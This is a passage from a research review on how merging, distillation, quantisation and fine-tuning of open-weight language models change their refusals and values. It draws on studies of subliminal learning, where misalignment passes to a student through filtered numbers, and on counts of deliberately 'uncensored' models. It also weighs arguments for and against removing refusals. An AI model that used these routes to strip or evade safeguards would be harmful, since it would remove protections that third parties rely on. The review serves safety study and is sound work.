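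$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i} w_i \Delta_i$$

$w_i$ sets how much of derivative $i$'s change goes into the merge. With two derivatives and $w_1 = w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the result is the average of their weights.

Averaging depends on the shared start. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a network computes the same function if two of its hidden units swap places along with their connections. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore do similar work in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from a common start leaves the units where they were and moves the weights only a short distance. For the average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

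$$L(\theta_{\text{avg}}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{K}{8}\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the loss and $K$ is an upper limit on its curvature. A merge of two nearby models can't do much worse than its parents do on average, provided the loss isn't sharply curved. That condition may fail for safety. If refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions, as Springer and colleagues argue, the bound leaves room for a large loss of refusals even when the parents are close together.

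Two derivatives may also have moved the same weight in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels both changes. TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) handles such conflicts in three steps. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and checks whether the total is positive or negative. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin et al., 2025) writes methods of this type as $\theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\, m_i \odot \Delta_i$, where the mask $m_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that determines which of a derivative's changes are kept.

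Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero. The first affects only refusals and the second only programming. An aligned derivative has weights (1, 0) and a programming derivative has (0, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which halves the aligned model's safety component. TIES leaves zeros out of its averages and gives (1, 1), so it preserves the safety component in full. But if learning to program had also moved the first weight to −1.5, plain averaging would set that weight to −0.25 and TIES would set it to −1.5. TIES resolves conflicts between changes by their size, so a large accidental change can override a smaller one made for safety.

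Halving the safety component of a model's weights can reduce refusals slightly or almost eliminate them, depending on the aligned model's safety margin. Let $s$ be that component, and suppose the log-odds that the model refuses a harmful request are $12s - 4$. The aligned model, with $s = 1$, refuses more than 99.9% of the time, and the averaged model, with $s = 0.5$, still refuses 88% of the time. If the log-odds are $12s - 9$ instead, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 5%.

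### Merges with safe and unsafe parents

Merging can weaken safety whether or not one of the parent models is unsafe. According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan et al., 2026) reports that safe parents can also produce an unsafe merge. The researchers fine-tuned aligned chat models on ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, programming and the Alpaca and Dolly instructions, then merged them. The merged models shared a vulnerability to jailbreaks, which the researchers trace to the model that all the parents started from.

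Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged aligned models with their own pretrained versions to reduce the overconfidence that alignment training causes. This worked, and some merged models were also more accurate than either original model. To check the effect on safety, they varied the mixture in steps of one tenth and ran two tests. ToxiGen concerns hateful language about social groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a lower score means the model knows less about them.

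| Share of aligned weights | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Moving one tenth of the way back towards the pretrained weights erased about two thirds of Gemma's improvement on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's. This is a problem for anyone who picks a merge by its accuracy. Gemma did best on a test of general knowledge with 40% aligned weights, but at that mixture its ToxiGen score was almost the same as the pretrained model's.

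Hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, stayed roughly flat, but this is only mildly reassuring. WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether it would help someone who asked for instructions, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely and keep the same score.

How much safety a merge loses probably depends on the starting model as well as the parents. Zhe and colleagues started from chat models that had already been through alignment training, so the effects of that training were part of $\theta_0$. The merging formula leaves those effects intact, along with any weaknesses in $\theta_0$, which fits their finding. Averaging shrank only the later changes, including any damage they had done to refusals. Hu and colleagues' sweep started from a pretrained model, so the task vector contained everything alignment training had added, and each step back toward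 that model shrank it. Hammoud and colleagues included a parent whose changes moved it away from safe behavior. The arithmetic suggests that merging two fine-tuned chat models should lose less safety than merging a chat model with its pretrained version. These studies can't confirm that, because they used different models and tests. An experiment that varied one parent's alignment and kept the refusal test the same would be more informative.

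Merging can also help with alignment. Yang and colleagues compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data, and found that merging models trained separately to be helpful, honest and harmless generally balanced the three aims better than mixing the data. People also use merging to restore safety that fine-tuning has removed.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging a pretrained model with its aligned version adds no new risk. The pretrained model is already public, and they consider it a "safety floor", meaning that any such merge is at least as safe. Their own results don't support this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below their pretrained model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored between 1.0 and 2.6 points above theirs on hazardous knowledge. Such small gaps could be noise, but merging doesn't guarantee that the result is as safe as the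 pretrained model. A model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so a merge can behave worse than both of the models it combines.

A bigger problem is that safety scores don't measure how useful a model is to someone with bad intentions. A pretrained model is hard for such a person to use because it follows instructions poorly. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the pretrained Gemma scored 19% and the aligned one 77%. The merge with 90% aligned weights scored 76%, although it had lost most of its improvement on ToxiGen. If merging also weakens refusals this much, which Hu and colleagues did not test, such a merge could be more dangerous than either parent.

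The floor is also the wrong comparison for ordinary users, who download a merged chat model expecting it to behave like the aligned model used to make it. Hu and colleagues do warn that any merged model needs rigorous safety testing before people rely on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A distilled model learns the behavior shown in its teacher's answers, so it can learn to refuse if those answers include refusals. If they cover only programming, the training loss doesn't measure whether the student handles a request for a poison the way the teacher would.

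Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a student model can also acquire traits that are never mentioned in its training data, an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The teacher then generated unrelated material, such as number sequences or code, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than a control student trained on output from a teacher without the trait. Misalignment spread from teacher to student in the same way.

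The teacher and student in these experiments began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On a given prompt, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

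$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta$$

The dot product of this step with $\delta$ is $\eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2$, which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models had different starting weights, the gap between their outputs would no longer be approximately $J\delta$, and this argument wouldn't apply.

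The theorem does not determine how far the student moves or whether the trait will show up in its answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the effect builds up. They compared each number sequence's log-probability under the prompt that gave the teacher its trait with its log-probability under neutral prompts. Sequences from a teacher with the trait are on average more probable under the trait prompt, but the difference for a single sequence was only weakly correlated (0.05 to 0.27) with the change that one training step on that sequence made to the student.

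Over 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. These correlations compare averages for ten groups of sequences, which makes the pattern look neater than it is for single examples. The total effect could still be large. In one experiment, students trained only on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time.

Transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models. But a shared starting model may not be strictly necessary. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trait passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' work.

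### How well subliminal learning replicates

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the number experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026). They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma3-4B, and added Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral. They couldn't repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's models because the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used is no longer available. They also tested new traits, which were preferences for particular actors and politicians, and a new task in which the teacher continued chess openings.

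The effect was strong in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control version. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, possibly partly because the researchers checked only the notation of the moves, so the training data could include illegal ones.

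Some preferences moved in the wrong direction. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The share of its replies that named a single animal, as asked, also fell from about 99% to about 50%. Before the training, Qwen declined to state a preference about politicians 20% to 25% of the time, and afterward it declined less often. That drop in refusals is too small to explain a rise from 0.06% to 78%, but it shows that a change in one preference can come with other, unintended changes.

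Single-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite because shorter numbers leave less room for a hidden signal. Inspecting the data didn't help much either, since a simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating the panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control's, where 0.5 is chance.

Egan and colleagues produced the effect on seven more tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. They also report that other researchers found it fragile, because the trait can disappear when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. Every student in the replication had the same starting weights as its teacher, and so would many hobbyists' students. For example, someone might use one derivative of Qwen to write training examples for another. If the first had drifted, checking the examples for harmful content might not stop the drift from passing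 to the second.

### What rounding does to refusals

Quantisation changes nearly every weight by a small amount. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of 16 values. For a group of weights ranging from −0.15 to 0.15, evenly spaced values are 0.02 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.01. The largest error is about 0.0006 with 8 bits and 0.05 with 2 bits.

Most studies find little change in safety at 8 bits and serious damage at 2 bits. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists judge models' answers to 1,067 risky questions. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 7.4% of the time, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit copy and 13.5% for a 2-bit copy. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repeated text 6.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original. Even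 2-bit compression did less harm than deliberately removing the model's refusals, which produced a copy that was unsafe 37.0% of the time.

The results for 4-bit copies vary widely. The method that best preserved safety in Kharinaev and colleagues' Llama model was the worst of three for a Mistral model. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The largest fall was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score had risen, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the problem.

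Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression to 4 bits made one model safer on one test and another model less safe on a different test. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at full precision. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful text 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test, and no 8-bit copy differed significantly from its original.

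The 4-bit Llama model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffled or random errors as large as the real rounding error raised refusals in some cases and lowered them in others, but the average change was close to zero, as the safety basin idea predicts for random changes. When Kaya subtracted the real rounding error from the original weights instead of adding it, the estimated effect also changed sign, though neither reversed model differed significantly from its original. Doubling the error enlarged the effect. The direction of the change seems to depend on the pattern of rounding errors, not just on the number of bits, although six random versions per model give only a rough comparison.

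This could explain why studies of the same model disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often in AWQ and GPTQ formats. Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ copy and slightly less compliance in a GPTQ copy. The studies used different prompts and files, and two files in the same format can contain different rounding errors. Both studies found that Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that people use to run models on ordinary computers, changed refusals very little.

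Some of the reported damage comes from measurement error. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models of under 2 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. A search for set phrases showed refusals falling by an average of 4.7 percentage points, but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after the researchers corrected the scores using human labels. An earlier version of the search had missed two thirds of the refusals in the human-labelled sample, partly because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search looked for a straight one.

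Tests of general ability are a poor substitute for tests of refusals. Kaya built a version of the Llama model with half the usual rounding error. Its predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. The language of the test also matters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that compressed models lost more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English.

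Compression can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when its stored weights stay the same. Some software saves memory by compressing the cache, the temporary record of a conversation that a model uses while it writes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. Someone who tested the downloaded file with ordinary settings would not see this failure.

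## What do communities change in the models they download, and why?

Most people who adapt an open-weight model seem to want it to do a particular job or run on a smaller machine. A much smaller group removes refusals on purpose, and a few companies have retrained a model to discuss political subjects that its developer had made it avoid. Many publish the results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

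### Model families

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A record can name the model that its maker started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes. If the fine-tune with more descendants had stopped refusing some requests, most of the 128 could have inherited the change.

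Some lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations. The family trees are incomplete because they include only the links that model makers recorded.

Alibaba's Qwen models have an especially large number of derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site in August 2026, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes other sites or defines a derivative more broadly. By Hugging Face's count, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so about half a day's additions would equal the 100 models in Khan and colleagues' safety study.

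### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' metadata, the records that list details such as a model's licence, languages and task. They scored two records as similar if they shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight. Fine-tunes from the same family had much more similar metadata than random pairs of models. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also had metadata more like each other's than like the parent's.

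Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the parent's record is a point $p$ and the record of child $i$ is $c_i = p + d + e_i$. Here $d$ is a shift that all the children share, and $e_i$ is an independent random change with an average of zero and an average squared length of $s^2$. The expected squared distances from child to parent and from child to child are

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c_i - p \rVert^2 = \lVert d \rVert^2 + s^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2 = 2s^2$$

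With no shared shift, siblings are farther from each other than from their parent, because two sets of random changes separate them instead of one. They are closer to each other only if the shared shift is larger than a typical individual change ($\lVert d \rVert^2 > s^2$). The sibling result therefore suggests that people who fine-tune the same model tend to change its record in the same direction. The children list fewer languages (usually keeping English), have shorter documentation and often carry more permissive licences.

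None of this shows that the models' values move in a common direction, because the records describe the models but do not measure their behavior. Some of the resemblance between siblings may even come from how their metadata is recorded. A fine-tune's metadata includes a tag naming its parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so including it in the comparison would make siblings look more alike.

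Researchers could check whether the values of a model's children shift in the same direction by giving the parent and children the same tests of refusals and opinions. In the experiment on sports teams, models trained to favour rival regions changed their political answers in mostly similar ways, which hints at a shared shift. If they do share one, testing a few children of a popular model would help predict how the rest behave; otherwise, each child needs its own test.

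### Documentation gets shorter

A model card is the page that documents a model, including its intended uses and known risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software often inserts.

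A short card can be adequate, since it can link to the parent's card for anything that hasn't changed. But a hospital choosing a derivative also needs to know what changed in the training data and settings, and whether anyone retested the refusals afterwards. The parent's card can't include this information, and its safety results may not hold for the derivative.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that information about training data has become scarcer across the whole site. Models whose makers disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but only about 39% in 2025. These figures include both original models and derivatives. For derivatives, the researchers considered only the data added by the derivative's maker, which is the data someone would want to inspect to find the cause of a change in behaviour.

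### Which derivatives people download

Most models on Hugging Face get little use, so counting models is a poor way to measure what people run. Longpre and colleagues instead used the site's internal download logs, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. They had people check by hand how 2,875 of the most popular models were made.

Supervised fine-tunes accounted for 21% of these downloads. Another 16% were of models with continued pretraining, which means training an existing model to predict more text, for example from one field or language. Quantised copies accounted for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been adapted two or more times.

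The sample covers about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, and it includes image generators and older text classifiers as well as chat models. It therefore can't show how common each kind of derivative is among language models today. Quantisation rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while merging fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

The suppliers of the models have changed too. Models from companies fell from 69% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from individual users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Longpre and colleagues describe new intermediaries that mostly convert other people's models into convenient formats. Three such organisations received more than 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Many people therefore get a model from an intermediary rather than from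 its developer.

### Deliberate removal of refusals

10a Labs tried to count the models whose makers had removed refusals on purpose. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for keywords that suggest refusals were removed, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that known producers had published. They then used a language model to sort the 17,727 repositories (pages that each hold one published set of files) they found. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, they identified 3,471 original models with refusals removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Merges and datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories.

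That equals about 0.6% of the public models on the site. The true share could be higher, since a keyword search misses models whose makers don't advertise what they have done. The figures count repositories, and several repositories may hold the same model in different formats. They also don't measure how many people use these models. No human checked a sample of the classifier's decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

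At least 1,055 producers published originals, and 61% of them published only one, but three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Models with refusals removed made up 74% and 80% of the output of two of these accounts. They made up only 6% of the third account's more than 26,000 models, which suggests that its owner converts whatever is available rather than favoring such models.

The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each. The rest averaged about two.

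Removing refusals has also become easier. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a program that automates the work came into use in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Models advertised as having no refusals may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### The case for user control

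Eric Hartford, who has published several of these models, defended the practice in *Uncensored Models* (2023). His simplest argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owner wants. He adds that refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel from a murderer's point of view, erotic role-play by adults, and asking how a bomb works out of curiosity, with no intention of building one.

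Hartford also objects to the values themselves. At the time, makers of open models often trained them on ChatGPT's answers, so the models picked up its refusals along with its helpfulness. He describes ChatGPT's values as American and politically progressive, and argues that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans all deserve models of their own. To build these, he says, each group needs a model that follows instructions but has no built-in values, so that it can add its own. He accepts that refusals are good in popular services open to the public.

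The ownership argument is persuasive for refusals that affect only the owner. It is weaker for refusals that affect other people, and cars and knives are awkward examples because the law restricts what their owners may do with them to protect others. Hartford's answer is that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife. That approach deals with harm after it happens, so it works only if someone can find the culprit and repair the damage. A person who loses their savings to a fraudster may never learn who wrote the messages, let alone which model the fraudster used.

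Legitimate work is a reason to reduce refusals, but it doesn't require removing all of them. A novelist can write a convincing poisoning scene without knowing a dose that would work. Removing refusals selectively is hard, though, because training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can sometimes make it answer harmful ones too. Someone who only wants help with a novel may therefore find it easier to download a model that refuses almost nothing.

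There is little evidence about how common each motive is. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists greater control, lower costs and better performance among the reasons for the growth of open models, but this applies to open models in general. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models with refusals removed. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

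General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Programs for sexual role-play or stories made up less than 6%. Applications classed as "ambiguous" could still be harmful. The proportions among users could also be very different, because people who run models privately, such as a novelist at home or a careful criminal, don't publish applications.

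### Removing a developer's political censorship

Some models refuse questions whose answers could embarrass a government. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled a large set of prompts that R1 refused and other models answered, all on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this behaviour to alignment training under constraints set by the state. Its examples include questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's political status, which led to refusals or the Chinese Communist Party's official line.

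The American company Perplexity responded with R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove this censorship. According to the model card, Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive or overly sanitised. Perplexity also reports that the model performs about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

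Microsoft later compared R1 1776 with its own adaptation of R1. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages, R1 1776 answered 99.1% and Microsoft's version 99.3%. The original R1 answered about 45%, so it did not block these topics consistently.

Microsoft trained its version on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 of safe behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the new model produced harmful content less than half as often as the original. Microsoft ran these tests on its own product, but they are good evidence that a company can remove political censorship and strengthen other safeguards in the same model. They also weaken Hartford's claim that people need a model without values before they can add their own, since Microsoft started with a model that already had many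 values, then replaced some and strengthened others.

It is unclear whether R1 1776 is neutral. Perplexity says the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual" information, but the model card doesn't identify the sources of the new answers. Perplexity's test measured evasion, so it could easily miss a slant in the other direction. Microsoft's rating of answer quality mainly measured relevance, which wouldn't reveal a slant either. An accurate answer is better than a refusal when the question is factual, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. But on a question of judgement, such as what Taiwan's status should be, a model that stops repeating one government's position may start repeating another's.

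Hugging Face users argued about this. In a post titled *Report*, c0rnP1ex accused the model of "blatant political bias" and anti-China propaganda. In another discussion, *Thank you, Perplexity*, a supporter responded to talk of "thought control" by pointing out that Perplexity had published a separate model and left the original available. A critic writing in Chinese told the company to publish its training data first and complained that it was adding to an existing bias.

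The supporter has a good point, because anyone who prefers DeepSeek's version can still use it. But the point applies less well to people who use a service without knowing which of the two models it is built on. The critic's demand also seems reasonable, since the data would show what replaced the censored answers.

Removing censorship can also fail without the maker noticing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, one at full precision and one compressed to 8 bits. The compressed copy refused ten groups of political topics that the full-precision copy answered. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was running the compressed one in its service, and it fixed the fault by 8 April 2025. The difference is surprising because 8-bit compression usually changes refusals very little. The new training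 may have moved the weights only just far enough to stop the censorship, so that small rounding errors brought it back.

### Local languages and cultures

A developer in California or Hangzhou can't anticipate the customs of every country where people will run its model. Hartford's argument about culture therefore seems strongest where a community has well-established norms. Japanese doctors have good reason to want a model that follows the Japan Medical Association's guidelines, even where these differ from what an American company would have chosen. If the original developer isn't interested in making one, adapting an existing model may be their only option.

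Open weights seem to widen participation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a GitHub report of a surge in contributors to generative AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub linked the surge indirectly to the availability of open tools.

But most adaptation doesn't serve local languages. Laufer and colleagues found that base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, and that the overall shift is strongly towards English. Of the models that list any language, more than 75% include English and 4.4% include Chinese, the next most common. The growing number of Chinese base models has not produced a similar shift towards Chinese.

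These lists record the languages that makers claim to support, so a derivative that lists only English may still answer in Swahili. A few good models for neglected languages could also matter a great deal to their speakers without affecting the overall trend. The figures therefore don't undermine the case for local adaptation, but they do suggest that it explains only a small part of what people do with the models they download.

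Adapting a model to a local language also doesn't have to mean adapting it to local values. A bank in Seoul may want a model that speaks natural Korean and refuses to help with fraud as firmly as the original does in English. The bank would have to test for this, since both fine-tuning and compression can affect safety differently in different languages.

### People who never chose the derivative

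The main argument against removing refusals is that it takes protection away from people who have no part in the decision. Training a model not to write malware, for example, mostly protects the computers of people other than the model's user. Those people don't download the derivative, agree to its terms or even know that it exists.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for such harm in 188 web-based AI applications and found 52 that ran on models without safeguards. These offered services such as hacking assistance, malicious code and sexual role-play. More broadly, they found evidence of such models in services that produced sexual content involving children. They also found 32 listings related to these models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers.

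Lin and colleagues report 11,598 models without safeguards. Their figure isn't comparable with 10a Labs' count because it includes pretrained models that never had safeguards to remove. One of those pretrained models had more than 19 million downloads, and most people who downloaded it may have wanted it only as a starting point for their own training.

Their evidence shows that criminals use these models, but not how much of the crime depends on them. Someone who can't get a model that never refuses might use a jailbreak, hire a programmer or give up. The more people would give up, the more harm removing refusals adds. Convenience probably matters, because a model that follows instructions well and never refuses takes less skill to use than a raw pretrained model or a jailbreak that may stop working.

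Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025. They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could still be a serious mistake, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released. They also concede that studies of the models' economic benefits are scarce, so there is little evidence about either harms or benefits.

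### Which values belong to the user?

A reasonable starting point for judging a change is whom it affects. If someone wants their model to swear, argue for lower taxes or discuss scripture as a believer would, the change mainly affects them, and the original developer has little claim to overrule it. If they want it to write ransomware, strangers could be harmed. On this view, people may change a model's tone, opinions and religious outlook, but have no right to remove refusals that protect others from serious harm.

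Microsoft's adaptation of R1 suggests that a maker can respect this distinction in practice. People still disagree about where several kinds of change belong.

Some communities change how models handle sexual content. Lin and colleagues include erotic role-play among the malicious uses they study, while Hartford considers it legal and legitimate. If all the participants and characters are adults, it is hard to identify a third party who is harmed. Sexual content about children, or about a real person who hasn't agreed to it, is different. A single refusal rule for "sexual content" covers all of these, so someone who removes it to allow role-play between adults may also lose the protection against the others.

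Dangerous knowledge raises a different problem, because most people who ask for it mean no harm. If one in 10,000 people who ask how a weapon works plans to use it, and the answer makes the difference in one out of 100 of those cases, a million answers would lead to one additional attack. That risk might be acceptable to allow open discussion of lock-picking, but not to provide instructions that could start an epidemic. Hartford is right that curiosity is different from violence, but a model can't reliably distinguish between them in a request.

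When a model runs on a private computer, its political opinions are usually the user's to choose. This is different when a company or government uses the same derivative in a service for millions of people, who may not know that anyone has altered its views. Hartford's own exception for public services is consistent with this distinction. But a modified model can easily move from private to public use. 10a Labs found 110 applications that made models with refusals removed available on the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to one without choosing or downloading it.

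Some safeguards protect the user, such as declining to encourage self-harm or contradicting a dangerous delusion. An adult who removes them from a personal copy may be entitled to take that risk. But if the adult shares the copy, a teenager in crisis could download it without knowing they were removed.

The developer's description of a refusal can't settle these disputes, because DeepSeek could say that silence about Tiananmen protects public order, and an American company could present a political preference as harm prevention. Someone who defends a refusal as protecting third parties should be able to name those people and explain how removing it would hurt them. That is easy when the model refuses to help with malware, but much harder when it refuses to give an honest account of a historical event. People who accept this test may still disagree about contested categories such as hate speech,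 because they differ on what counts as harm.

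## How can people who adapt a model keep its safety?

People who fine-tune a model can often keep most of its refusals while losing only a little performance on the new task. They can choose the training data carefully, add safety examples, limit how far training changes the model, or repair the weights afterwards. These methods require someone who wants to keep the base model's behaviour and is willing to measure it.

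### Choosing the training data

Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients weaken refusals most, and they built a filter based on this finding. In each batch, the filter drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, computes a gradient for each remaining example, and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch. It needs no safety data but increases computation by 51%.

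They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in sequence. The filter cut Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate over the four stages from 36.7% to 10.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.2% to 18.3%. The original models' rates were 2.1% and 3.2%, so the filter left much of the damage in place. Task performance rose slightly for Qwen and barely changed for Llama. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

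In a 2026 paper, Jung and colleagues describe SAFE-DRIFT, which selects training data to limit how much the model's answers to a set of reference prompts can change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions, using reference prompts about truthfulness and social bias. Medical accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points with randomly chosen examples, and the truthfulness score fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.9. The method avoided almost half of the loss in truthfulness but gave up more than half of the medical gain, because most of the examples that helped with medicine also changed weights that the reference answers depended on.

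If the average divergence on the reference prompts is $D$, the probability of any chosen kind of bad answer is guaranteed to rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average across those prompts. A divergence of 0.0002 allows a rise of at most one percentage point. The medical experiment used a limit of 1, which allows a rise of about 71 points, so the guarantee was weak there and the evidence comes from the test scores.

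In the other paper, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 100,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. The model rated only 27.68% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe for patients, though a hospital could easily assume that such records were good training data.

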